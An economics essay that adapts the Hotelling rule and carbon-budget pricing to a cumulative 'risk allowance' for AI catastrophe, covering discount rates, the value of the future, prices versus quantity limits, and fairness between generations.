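All these tests check whether owners behave as Hotelling predicted. A planner uses the rule as advice, which can be good even if owners don't follow it. Kronenberg (2008) considers the simple form of the rule clearly refuted by the evidence and asks, in *Should We Worry About the Failure of the Hotelling Rule?*, whether its failure means that society misses the best outcome. The failure matters for a risk allowance only if its causes would also mislead a planner.

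Falling pressure limits how fast a company can pump an oil field, and a mine can't easily change its output. CNRS's *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool* reports on two researchers who think the Hotelling rule fails for energy and minerals because it was never designed for them, and who want to replace it with one closer to geological reality. Risk spending has no similar limit, since a society could use its whole allowance in a single training run. Market power also isn't a concern as long as one planner controls the allowance.

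Other causes do carry over to risk. Technology made extraction cheaper, and safety research may likewise reduce the risk of each advance, which would change the best path. Companies tend to mine their best deposits first, so extraction today makes later extraction more expensive, and the rent rises more slowly than the interest rate. The same would happen with risk if a society's most valuable opportunities did not come back once taken, but the basic model assumes a new set every year.

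Surprises are probably the most important cause. In 1987 the US Geological Survey saw at most a 5 percent chance that 222 billion barrels of oil or more remained to be discovered and developed. By Livernois's count, the world produced 478 billion barrels over the next two decades and still had proved reserves of more than 1,000 billion. Each such surprise lowers the rent. *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) shows that the price rises at the discount rate between explorations, jumps up or down when the results come in, and follows Hotelling's rule only on average. A planner for AI should expect similar jumps in the rent whenever new evidence changes the estimated risk of future steps, and such a jump would not mean that anyone had made a mistake.

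British coal shows how large the revisions can be. Fouquet recounts that a geologist estimated in 1861 that the country's coal would last 1,100 years. An industrialist put it at 212 years in 1863, and the economist William Stanley Jevons put it at 80 in 1865. The estimates differed mainly because the three expected consumption to grow at different rates, and little because of coal mined in the meantime. Jevons's forecast of that growth turned out to be far too high. The rent on coal rose from about 40 percent of the pre-tax price in 1857 to 70 percent in 1872, though Fouquet allows that this may be a coincidence. Fouquet finds that over several centuries energy markets mostly ignored resource limits and then perhaps overreacted in a crisis.

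Nordhaus had seen how that could happen. Investors who plan to resell within a year only need the rent to rise at the rate of interest over that year, and a rent of zero meets this condition for as long as the resource lasts. Someone has to add up the planned use over several decades and compare it with the stock, and Nordhaus thought very few people had the ability or perhaps even the desire to do this. A government could do it for a risk allowance, but one that expects to leave office in four years has much the same incentives as those investors. If it charges nothing for risk, it gets the benefits at once, and the shortage appears only under its successors.

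## Counting the catastrophe itself as a loss

The Hotelling rule puts a price on risk only because the total allowed is limited, and that price leaves out the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. In the earlier example, a training run with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe must bring at least $46 billion of benefits. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a future that produces $72 trillion a year forever, which is less than the world produces now. Discounted at 3 percent, that future is worth $2,400 trillion. A 0.1 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $2.4 trillion, more than 50 times the $46 billion.

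The loss also affects when to take risks, even when the total risk is fixed. People get fifty more years if a catastrophe happens in 2080 rather than 2030, so a society that counts the loss has a reason to take its risks later.

### The two-part price of risk

The reasoning behind the Hotelling rule extends directly to this case. Let U(t) be the value of everything a society enjoys in year t, including the benefits B(r) of that year's risk. It enjoys U(t) only if no catastrophe has happened yet, which has probability e^(−H(t)). The society therefore makes

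∫ e^(−ρt − H(t)) U(t) dt

as large as possible while keeping cumulative hazard at or below R. This counts life after a catastrophe as worth nothing. If people would live on in worse conditions, U is the difference.

Now suppose the society adds a tiny amount of hazard, ε, in year t. It gains εB′(r) in that year if it has survived so far. It also uses up ε of the allowance, and it lowers its chance of reaching every later year by the fraction ε. On the best path the gain equals the two costs:

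e^(−ρt − H(t)) B′(r(t)) = λ + ∫ e^(−ρs − H(s)) U(s) ds, with the integral running over all years s after t.

The price of risk is thus the constant rent of the limit, λ, plus the expected discounted value of everything a catastrophe would destroy. For a society that has survived to year t, the same price in that year's money is

p(t) = λe^(ρt + H(t)) + V(t),

where V(t) is the value of its future at that date. Kalkuhl and Edenhofer (2013), in *Managing the climate rent*, derive a price of the same form for fossil fuels. It combines the discounted value of fuel left in the ground at the end of the plan with the later damage and higher extraction costs that burning a unit today causes.

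The price no longer simply rises at the discount rate. Conditional on survival, it grows at

p′/p = ρ + r − U/p.

The hazard rate r appears because a society that doesn't survive can't use the allowance it saved. The last term works like the dividend on a share. Once a year has passed safely, a catastrophe can no longer take away that year's benefits, so a later catastrophe would destroy less.

This last term always at least cancels the hazard rate. Marginal benefits fall, so r units of risk bring at least r times the benefit of the last unit, and U is at least rp as long as the rest of life has some value. The price therefore never grows faster than ρ, however dangerous the period.

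With the benefits assumed earlier, where doubling a year's risk brings $100 billion, the loss swamps the rent. At $2.4 trillion per 0.001 of hazard, a society with a 10 percent limit would use only about 6 percent of its allowance in the first century. The limit matters more if AI brings larger benefits. Suppose doubling the risk brings $5 trillion, V stays at $2,400 trillion, and the discount rate is still 3 percent. If one ignores the small effect of H on the price, the starting rent is

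λ = V / (e^(V/λ₀) − 1),

where λ₀ is the starting rent under a bare limit. Prices in the table are in trillions of dollars per 0.001 of hazard.

| Year | Price under a bare limit | Full price (rent + value at stake) | Allowance left, bare limit | Allowance left, full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 3.7 (1.3 + 2.4) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.1 (1.7 + 2.4) | 74% | 82% |
| 23 | 4.6 | 5.0 (2.6 + 2.4) | 50% | 63% |
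| 50 | 10.2 | 8.2 (5.8 + 2.4) | 22% | 33% |
| 100 | 45.8 | 28.3 (25.9 + 2.4) | 5% | 8% |

The full price starts about 60 percent above the bare-limit price but at first grows by only about 1 percent a year, and after 29 years it falls below the bare-limit price. The two price paths have to cross because both use up the same total allowance. Under the full price, half of the allowance lasts 33 years instead of 23.

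### What carbon budgets show

Climate economists have worked out similar prices for carbon budgets. The size of a budget depends on the temperature target and on how much risk of exceeding it people will accept. *The safe carbon budget* (van der Ploeg, 2018) calculates that the world could emit 1,228 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2015 onwards if it accepted a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2 °C. The budget falls to 994 billion tonnes at a 10 percent chance and 766 billion at 1 percent.

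If only the budget counts, the carbon price should follow the Hotelling rule. Gollier (2024), in *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle*, found that carbon prices in 767 model runs from the database of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, rose by an average of 7 percent a year after inflation between 2020 and 2050, much faster than market interest rates. Prices that rise so fast start too low, which leaves too much of the emissions cutting for later. Gollier blames the emission paths that the modellers had to follow, which probably reflected political resistance to a high price.

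Some of the gap is justified. Faster economic growth means more emissions to cut, so meeting a fixed budget tends to cost most when people are rich. Early cuts therefore pay off mainly in good times, as shares do, and must offer a higher return than a safe bond. In Gollier's main calculation for the European Union, the interest rate is 1.2 percent and the expected carbon price grows by 3.5 percent a year, from $214 a tonne in 2021–2035 to $362 in 2036–2050. Keeping the price at its early 2021 level of $40 for the first 15 years would raise the welfare cost of meeting the budget by 24 percent. Starting at $150 would raise it by only 3 percent, even though the price would have to grow by 6.4 percent a year.

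A similar premium might apply to a risk allowance. If AI progress is most valuable when the economy is booming, the allowance will be scarcest when people are rich.

Gollier's calculation leaves out the damage from warming that stays within the budget. Goulder and Mathai showed in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* (2000) that counting this damage makes the best carbon price start higher than the Hotelling rule implies, as *The Impact of Socio-Economic Inertia and Restrictions on Net-Negative Emissions* (2021) recounts. Van der Ploeg's model splits the price into a part for damage, which grows with the world economy at 2 percent a year, and a part for scarcity, which grows at the real interest rate of 4.4 percent.

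| What the carbon price counts | Starting price per tonne | Yearly growth | Total emissions (billion tonnes) | Fossil fuel use ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | $12 | 2% | 2,328 | 78 years |
| Budget only | $16 | 4.4% | 994 | 47 years |
| Damage and budget | $22 | 2% on $12, 4.4% on $10 | 994 | 49 years |
| Damage raised 2.8-fold, no budget | $34 | 2% | 994 | 56 years |

With both parts, the price starts $6 higher than under the budget alone and ends lower, at $119 instead of $128. The scarcity part is smaller than it would be alone because the charge for damage already discourages some emissions. The rent on risk in the example above likewise falls, from $2.3 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

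Coppens and Venmans (2025), in *The welfare properties of climate targets*, derive a growth formula much like the one for risk. If we leave aside gains from better technology, the carbon price should grow at the discount rate minus the ratio of marginal damage to the price. With a discount rate of 3.3 percent and warming of 2 °C in 2100, the best price starts at $152 a tonne, and its annual growth rate is 1.6 percent in 2020 and 2.6 percent in 2050.

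They also estimate the cost of ignoring damage. They set the size of the damage so that weighing costs against benefits leads to 2 °C in 2100, then compare this path with the cheapest one that reaches the same temperature under a cumulative limit. The path under the limit saves $11.8 trillion by 2050 but loses $16.3 trillion afterwards, a net loss of $4.5 trillion, or about 0.1 percent of consumption. For 1.5 °C, the net loss is only $0.7 trillion, but it rises to $23 trillion under a less suitable limit, one that applies to the heat trapped by greenhouse gases and only from 2100 onwards.

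So a cumulative limit can work fairly well even when the planner ignores the loss. This is less reassuring for AI risk. Emissions paths stay close together partly because replacing power stations and factories quickly is expensive, but a society can take a large part of its AI risk in a single training run.

The 2021 study, from the Dutch environmental agency PBL, also finds starting prices more than twice the Hotelling level, but its model doesn't include damage. Prices start higher because technology gets cheaper with experience, emissions can fall only so fast, and the model bans net-negative emissions. The ban has a close parallel in risk, because a society can't take back a risk it has already run. With the ban alone, the carbon price starts about twice as high but still grows at the Hotelling rate until emissions reach zero.

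### If the price is right, why have a limit?

The commenter on *Risk Contracts* who preferred to weigh each risk directly has a point here. A planner who knows V and the hazard of every step could subtract V times the hazard from each step's benefit and approve the step if the result is positive. Adding a limit on total hazard would then either change nothing or forbid risks that the planner considers worth taking. In the $5 trillion example, a planner without a limit would take a hazard of 0.003 a year and pass the 10 percent limit after 35 years.

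Climate targets have drawn the same criticism. Van der Ploeg cites an estimate by Fitzpatrick and Kelley that such targets reduce welfare by 5 percent, because they are too strict and too slow to adapt when conditions change. He thinks this loss may be worth accepting if a simple target gets politicians to act. But as the last row of the table suggests, people who want to stay below 2 °C because they think economists have underestimated the damage could instead raise the damage estimate and drop the budget.

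One reply is that the limit is meant to protect people's rights rather than maximise benefits. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill never agreed to the risk, and many would gain little from it. If they have a right not to face more than a certain risk, large gains to others don't override that right. The limit should then be stricter than the planner would choose, and λ measures how much benefit society gives up to respect the limit.

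This is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't clearly support a single total for all time. Rights belong to people, and someone born in 2070 was never exposed to the risks of 2030. A limit on each person's lifetime risk fits the argument better. The two limits are nearly the same for an 18-month takeoff, but they differ over a century.

Another reply is that nobody can estimate V, the value of humanity's future. Kalkuhl and Edenhofer point out that maximising expected welfare becomes impossible if extreme climate damage is likely enough, because the expected loss is then infinite. In that case a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations can serve as insurance. V is at least as hard to estimate as climate damage, since it depends on how many people might live and how much they count. A planner who has no limit and estimates V at a tenth of its true value accepts ten times too much hazard.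 In the $5 trillion example, this raises the risk of catastrophe over 30 years from 9 percent to 59 percent. Under a 10 percent limit, the planner would have had to stop after three and a half years.

The limit R protects against a mistaken V only if society chooses it on other grounds. A planner who derives R from the same mistaken V will set it too high. The limit also doesn't protect against underestimated hazards. If assessors report half the true hazard of every step, a society that believes it is keeping to 10 percent runs a 19 percent risk.

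### Prices or quantities

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a regulator who is unsure of producers' costs should set a price or fix an amount. Under a price, producers adjust to their true costs but may make too much or too little. Under a fixed amount, the total is certain but may cost far more than it is worth. The advantage of the price is approximately

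Δ = σ²(G″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, and C″ is how fast marginal cost rises with output. G″ is how fast marginal benefit changes with output, and it is negative when each further unit is worth less than the last. Setting a fixed amount is better than setting a price when marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it is safer to order the flights than to offer a price and hope to get enough.

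For AI risk, the product is safety, or hazard avoided. Taken alone, Weitzman's formula favours a price here, although people often cite him in support of firm limits on dangerous things. The expected loss from cumulative hazard H is V(1 − e^(−H)), which is almost a straight line for small H. At H = 0.1, another unit of hazard does about 10 percent less harm than the first, so there is no sudden disaster like the one in the rescue example. Crossing a limit is such a disaster only for someone who already believes, perhaps on moral grounds, that crossing it is much worse than approaching it. Uncertainty about V doesn't strengthen the case for a limit either, because in Weitzman's model uncertainty about benefits hurts both methods equally.

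Two of Weitzman's qualifications do favour a limit. The formula assumes that the cost of safety and its benefit vary independently. If a model that is unusually hard to make safe is also unusually dangerous, a price leads its developer to cut back on safety where it matters most. When the benefit curve is nearly straight, a limit does better than a price if the covariance between marginal cost and marginal benefit is more than half the variance of marginal cost. This seems quite plausible for frontier AI, although nobody has measured it. Weitzman also notes that a badly judged price can go wrong by an almost unlimited amount, and expects planners often to prefer limits because they are better for avoiding "very bad planning mistakes".

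Prices also work better when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because those who can supply safety cheaply then supply more of it. With only a few AI companies using similar methods, this advantage is small.

### Keeping the promise

A limit can also bind future governments. A government that only charges a price can lower its estimate of V whenever a profitable project fails the test, and companies have a strong incentive to argue for this. A published total with a running count makes it easier to see when a government loosens its standard.

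How the government divides the total matters as well. Kalkuhl and Edenhofer compare permits that companies can save or borrow with permits valid for only one period. If companies can shift permits over time, the market finds the best path, so the government doesn't have to calculate it. But companies that doubt the government's promises discount the future too heavily and use their permits too early. One-period permits avoid this problem, though the government then has to work out the schedule itself. AI companies have good reason to expect the rules to change, so yearly allotments look safer than a total they can spend whenever they like.

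The limit gets harder to keep over time, whatever form it takes. In the $5 trillion example, a training run with a 0.1 percent risk must bring $3.7 trillion of benefits if it happens at the start, and $8.2 trillion if it happens after 50 years. A government that cared only about expected benefits would accept $2.4 trillion in both cases.

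## The discount rate and the case for spending early

In the basic model, a society spends more of its risk allowance early only because it discounts the future, and the discount rate determines how much more. The table applies the basic formula to a society with a 10 percent limit and η = 1.

| Discount rate (ρ) | Hazard used in the first year | Chance of catastrophe in the first year | Half the allowance gone after | Left after 100 years |
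|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 1 in 9,500 | 693 years | 90% |
| 1% | 0.0010 | 1 in 950 | 69 years | 37% |
| 3% | 0.0031 | 1 in 320 | 23 years | 5% |
| 5% | 0.0051 | 1 in 195 | 14 years | 0.7% |

Two people who agree on what AI can do and how dangerous it is can still disagree by centuries about when to take the risk.

### What the rate is made of

*Why wait?* traces discounting to three origins: impatience, the danger of never collecting the reward, and a standard of value that changes, as it does when an economy grows. The British government's 3.5 percent discount rate for public projects has a term for each, and Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) writes it as δ + L + μg. Here δ is pure time preference, which means caring less about people's welfare merely because it comes later. L is the chance that a disaster wipes out the benefits first. The last term reflects economic growth,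 because an extra pound is worth less to richer people. Economists call the version that combines δ and L the Ramsey formula.

If B(r) measures welfare rather than money, only δ and L belong in ρ. L must exclude the risk of an AI catastrophe, because the calculations already include it as H.

The best-known dispute about these numbers followed the Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report on climate change for the British government. Stern thought that every generation's welfare should count equally, and discounted future welfare by only 0.1 percent a year to account for the chance that humanity dies out. Adding the growth term brought his central rate to 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus started from the returns people earn on investments and arrived at 4.5 percent. According to *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), the two rates lead to radically different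 views on how much to cut emissions.

Nordhaus's approach is hard to apply to a risk allowance because no market shows how people would trade a risk of extinction today against one in 2100. Other evidence of how people behave gives very different answers. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average, whereas models of whole economies typically use about 5 percent. At 33 percent, half the allowance would be gone in a little over two years. *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change* (Stern, 2013) criticizes economists who apply standard discounting because they give too little attention to how large the damage could be. That criticism applies even more strongly to a catastrophe that could end the economy.

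Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 scholars who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals, and 197 responded. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, and 38 percent chose a value between zero and 0.1 percent. But the median was 0.5 percent, the mean 1.1 percent and the highest answer 8 percent. With η = 1 and no other dangers, the allowance has a half-life of 139 years at the median rate and 63 years at the mean. So even specialists disagree about whether most of the risk should fall within one lifetime.

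They came closer to agreeing on the overall discount rate for money. The median was 2 percent, which more than three-quarters found acceptable. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues are similarly optimistic about agreement among philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. However, the 2018 survey asked about public projects whose payoffs had already been adjusted for risk. Its answers on pure time preference are more relevant to a risk allowance than the 2 percent rate.

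### Reasons to spend early

If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends civilisation in 2060, any allowance still unspent will be useless. Growiec and Prettner show that this kind of danger always adds to the discount rate. In their model, a selfish person discounts at m + M, where m is the yearly chance of dying individually and M is the yearly chance of human extinction. A family that replaces everyone it loses discounts only at M, because children can carry on after a parent's death but not after extinction. They conclude, paradoxically, that the more people fear extinction, the more impatient they become and the less they want to invest in preventing it.

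By similar reasoning, a society with no pure time preference that raises its estimate of dangers unrelated to AI from 0.1 to 1 percent a year should take ten times as much AI risk in the first year. But 1 percent a year is very pessimistic, since it means a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century. A rate of 3 percent would mean 95 percent. At Stern's 0.1 percent, the chance is just under 10 percent, and humanity has an even chance of surviving 693 years. Unrelated dangers alone therefore justify spending the allowance quickly only for someone who thinks humanity probably won't last the century anyway.

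The needs of people alive today are a stronger reason to spend early. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately would then raise life expectancy even if it carried a 96 percent risk of killing everyone.

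A planner who counts only people now alive has reason to spend the risk allowance early even without pure time preference, because later benefits reach fewer of them. If the average person has 40 years left and the chance of death is the same every year, about 2.5 percent of these people die each year, so the planner should use ρ = 2.5 percent, which gives a half-life of 28 years. For people with ten years left, the half-life is seven years. Bostrom likewise finds that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

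The result depends on leaving out everyone born later. In Growiec and Prettner's model, births cancel out individual deaths for a family of constant size, so if M is 0.1 percent, the half-life rises back from 28 years to 693. Bostrom doesn't claim that only existing people matter. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom tells a critic that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, though it may be one part of a better view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still calls the paper's support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

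### The case for a rate near zero

Drupp and colleagues list Ramsey among the prominent economists who thought that each generation's well-being should count equally. But Ramsey did discount the future in an after-dinner talk he gave before his 1928 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) discuss. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation is that Ramsey was describing a personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. People may care less about the distant future in their own lives without thinking that a government should.

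The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. At a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, which is very hard to defend. Parfit accepted that distant effects are often less certain and that later people may be richer, but thought these reasons should be counted separately, because they don't grow with time at the steady rate that discounting implies.

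This seems right for a risk allowance. Governments can estimate the danger of nuclear war and revise the estimate when the danger changes. No such evidence supports pure time preference, which gives the most weight to the generation that happens to be making the decision. That leaves a rate of perhaps 0.1 percent, or somewhat more for people worried about other dangers.

### Why the rate can't be exactly zero

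With a rate of exactly zero and no end date, there is no best path. Suppose the benefit each year is proportional to the square root of that year's risk. If a society spreads its allowance evenly over T years, the total benefit is

T × √(R/T) = √(RT).

Spreading the allowance over 100 years brings twice as much benefit as spreading it over 25, and spreading it over 400 years doubles the benefit again. Whatever plan the society chooses, a longer one is better. But if it keeps postponing, it never takes any risk and so gets no benefit.

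Any positive discount rate solves this problem in theory, but not always usefully. The natural hazard of less than 1 in 870,000 a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite would give the allowance a half-life of at least 600,000 years. Using it sooner requires another reason, such as an end date. With a discount rate of zero and an end date 100 years away, the society uses 1 percent of its allowance each year. In general, if η = 1, an end date 1/ρ years away with no discounting gives the same initial rate of spending as discounting at ρ forever.

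At low rates, the end date therefore matters far more than the exact rate. If the allowance must last 100 years, half of it is gone after 50 years at a rate of zero and after 49 years at 0.1 percent. Without an end date, spending half at 0.1 percent would take 693 years. At 3 percent the end date hardly matters, because it only shortens that time from 23 years to 21.5. If economic growth will make later generations richer, so that they need the benefits less, a society also has a reason to start early even if it counts everyone's welfare equally.

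### What happened when climate economists changed the rate

In *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019) tested how much discounting matters under a fixed carbon budget. They ran a detailed model of the world's economy and energy system with discount rates from 1 to 8 percent, seven budgets and three assumptions about technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These are their results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes from 2011 to 2100, with all the removal technologies available.

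| | At 5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year in which net emissions reach zero | 2072 | 2079 |
| Overshoot of the budget | 46% | 16% |

The lower rate makes the starting price 2.6 times as high. In the basic model of a risk allowance, the same change makes the starting rent 2.5 times as high. The models are too different for this match to mean much, but in both, a planner with a lower discount rate charges more at the start and raises the charge more slowly.

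The overshoot is the amount by which the world exceeds its budget before removing the excess from the air. A high discount rate makes overshooting attractive because it gives less weight to the cost of removal decades later. For every percentage point added to the rate, the overshoot grew by 11.7 percentage points when all the removal technologies were available, but by only 1.6 points without them. A society can't exceed a risk allowance now and remove the excess later, so any overshoot breaks the limit.

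The discount rate also determined how the costs of meeting the target were divided between generations. At 5 percent, the generation of 2080–2110 paid about four times as large a share of the economy as the generation of 2020–2050. At 2 to 3 percent, the shares were about equal. Emmerling and colleagues recommend 2 to 3 percent partly for this reason, although climate models usually use 5 to 6 percent, in line with market interest rates.

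### When impatience is a reason to wait

Impatience can count against taking risks early. A catastrophe would take away the years just ahead, which even an impatient society values almost fully, while many of the benefits of AI may come much later. Suppose a training run has a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and, if it goes well, raises everyone's welfare by 2 percent for ever, starting in 30 years. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the gain is worth about 1.5 percent of the society's whole future, so the run is worth the risk. At 3 percent, the gain is worth only about 0.8 percent, so the society should refuse.

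Under a bare limit, this kind of delay doesn't affect the path, because it shrinks every benefit by the same factor. But the delay matters once the society counts the catastrophe as a loss. In the earlier example, where doubling a year's risk brings $5 trillion and a catastrophe destroys $72 trillion a year, half the allowance is gone after

(1/ρ) ln(1 + e^(V/2λ₀))

years. A delay of 30 years multiplies λ₀, the starting rent under a bare limit, by e^(−30ρ) and leaves V, the value of the future, unchanged.

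| Discount rate | Half-life under a bare limit | Half-life counting the loss, benefits at once | Half-life counting the loss, benefits after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 99 years | 111 years |
| 3% | 23 years | 33 years | 51 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 20 years | 49 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 10 years | 106 years |

When benefits are delayed, raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 percent still makes the society spend its risk allowance faster, but raising it to 10 percent makes it spend much more slowly. At that rate, the benefits are worth so little compared with the loss that the society takes a hazard of only 0.0005 a year for about two centuries. Bostrom finds that discounting can similarly delay or hasten the launch of superintelligence, depending on how much better life would be afterwards.

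*Why wait?* describes the same logic for losses in general. Someone who discounts the future should postpone a loss for as long as it grows more slowly than the discount rate. If the loss always grows more slowly, they postpone it forever, which is how people and governments can end up with ruinous debts.

### Fairness between generations

At a discount rate of 3 percent, the first 25 years use 53 percent of the allowance and carry a 5.4 percent risk of catastrophe. The next three 25-year periods carry risks of 2.6, 1.2 and 0.6 percent. This isn't obviously unfair to later generations, who take less risk themselves and inherit any benefits of the earlier risks, such as cures for diseases. But they had no say in those earlier risks and lose everything if one ends in catastrophe, while the first generation never bears the risks its successors take.

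In 1974 the economist Robert Solow asked what fairness requires when generations share an exhaustible resource. He used the philosopher John Rawls's max-min rule, which judges a plan by how well the worst-off generation does. The rule fails for a risk allowance on its own, for the same reason a zero discount rate does: dividing the allowance equally among endlessly many generations leaves each with nothing. Solow's answer for natural resources was that early generations may use them up if they build enough capital to compensate. In a later lecture, *Almost practical step toward sustainability*, he says that using non-renewable resources is sustainable only if society "replaces used-up resources with something else".

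By this standard, a generation may use most of the allowance if it leaves behind cures, wealth and safer ways of building AI, but not if it uses it on entertainment that leaves nothing for later. Solow's condition works less well for risk than for oil. People born after the oil is gone can enjoy the factories and knowledge that replaced it, whereas later generations benefit from a risk only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. If it does, the people who die or are never born get no compensation.

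Later generations may also refuse to accept the total allowance. If everyone uses the same constant discount rate, a new generation has no reason to change the timing, since it would choose the plan it inherited for the remaining allowance. But it has a reason to ask for more, because the last unit of risk becomes more valuable over time. After 25 years, that unit is worth 2.1 times as much as at the start if the discount rate is 3 percent, and 3.5 times as much if it is 5 percent, but only 2.5 percent more if it is 0.1 percent. A society that spends early therefore leaves its successors more tempted to break the limit.

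Suppose each generation gives in and grants itself a new 10 percent allowance every 25 years, then follows the 3 percent path until the next renewal. Each generation uses only about half of its allowance, but the total risk still comes to 20 percent over one century and 36 percent over two.

Discount rates that decline over time can also lead a new generation to change when the allowance is spent, even if it accepts the total. The British government's rate falls after 30 years, as Oxera explains. Suppose a society discounts at 3 percent for 30 years and 1 percent after that. Its plan leaves 67 percent of the allowance at year 30 and then uses 1 percent of the remainder each year. But if the government at year 30 restarts the discount schedule, it will begin by using 1.65 percent of the remainder a year, and a government 30 years later can do the same. This doesn't happen if the rate falls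 because the society has survived long enough to think that other dangers are smaller than it feared. The later government will have seen the same evidence, so it will want the lower rate too.

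## Growing benefits against diminishing marginal utility

The basic model assumes that a unit of risk brings the same benefits whenever a society takes it. But a new AI system might do more good in 2060 than today, because there would be more laboratories and factories for it to run. Suppose the benefit of any given amount of risk grows at a rate g, so that risk spending of r in year t brings e^(gt)B(r). On the best path the discounted marginal benefit must still be the same at every date:

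e^((g − ρ)t) B′(r(t)) = λ.

If the marginal benefit is again proportional to r^(−η), risk spending changes at a rate of (g − ρ)/η a year. When g is below ρ, spending falls, and the full path is

r(t) = ((ρ − g)/η) R e^(−(ρ − g)t/η).

This is the earlier formula with ρ − g in place of ρ, so growth in benefits has the same effect as a lower discount rate. With ρ = 3 percent and η = 1, the first half of the allowance lasts 23 years if benefits don't grow, 69 years if they grow by 2 percent a year, and 693 years if they grow by 2.9 percent.

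If g equals or exceeds ρ, the planner can always do better by postponing some of the spending, as with a discount rate of zero, so no best path exists unless there is an end date. If benefits grow by 5 percent a year, ρ is 3 percent and the allowance must last 100 years, the society uses 0.3 percent of it in the first year and 2.3 percent in the last, and half is still left after 72 years.

### What happens as people get richer

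Whether g is that high depends on what the benefits are. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by some percentage. One percent of a rich society's consumption buys more than one percent of a poor society's, but each extra dollar matters less to people who already have a lot. Economists usually assume that the welfare from an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption per person and γ is the curvature of utility. With γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar, and with γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. A one percent gain is then worth an amount proportional to c × c^(−γ), or c^(1−γ). If consumption grows at a rate G,

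g = (1 − γ)G.

The table assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year, ρ = 1 percent and η = 1.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | Yearly change in the value of a percentage gain | Yearly change in risk spending | Half the allowance gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1% | No best path | – |
| 1 | 0 | −1% | 69 years |
| 1.5 | −1% | −2% | 35 years |
| 2 | −2% | −3% | 23 years |
| 3 | −4% | −5% | 14 years |

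With γ = 2, spending falls by 3 percent a year. A planner with constant benefits and a 3 percent discount rate would follow the same path, but the planner here discounts future welfare by only 1 percent. The rest of the front-loading comes from expecting later generations to be richer and need the gains less.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and note that most estimates from people's behaviour lie above 1. When γ is above 1, growth favours early spending, and faster growth favours it more. If consumption grew by 10 percent a year with γ = 2, the society would spend half the allowance in about six years. This calculation takes growth as given, though growth would depend on how much AI risk the society had taken.

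### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) uses the same kind of utility function to analyze how much risk faster growth is worth. A society chooses how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year it runs. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors' consumption then stays constant forever. The society determines the total risk by weighing the gains against what extinction would destroy, rather than starting with a fixed allowance.

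The answer depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (c u′(c)).

Here u(c) is the welfare from a year of life and u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6. Running the AI for another year gives survivors 10 percent more consumption in every future year. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all those years, which costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption. The AI is therefore worth running at first. But as people get richer, v rises, and the society should stop when

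v(c) = growth rate / hazard rate = 10.

The discount rate and the size of the population don't matter, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people must become 55 times richer before it reaches 10. With γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 quickly. Two planners who disagree only about whether γ is 1 or 2 would choose allowances that differ by a factor of nine. The result is just as sensitive to the hazard. At 2 percent a year, the society should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the AI should stay off at every γ in the table. Jones made up both hazard rates to illustrate the trade-off.

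Without AI, growth of 2 percent a year would raise consumption by 57 percent in 23 years. Under the rule with γ = 2, a society that waited that long would no longer want to switch the AI on, unless the AI had become safer or more useful.

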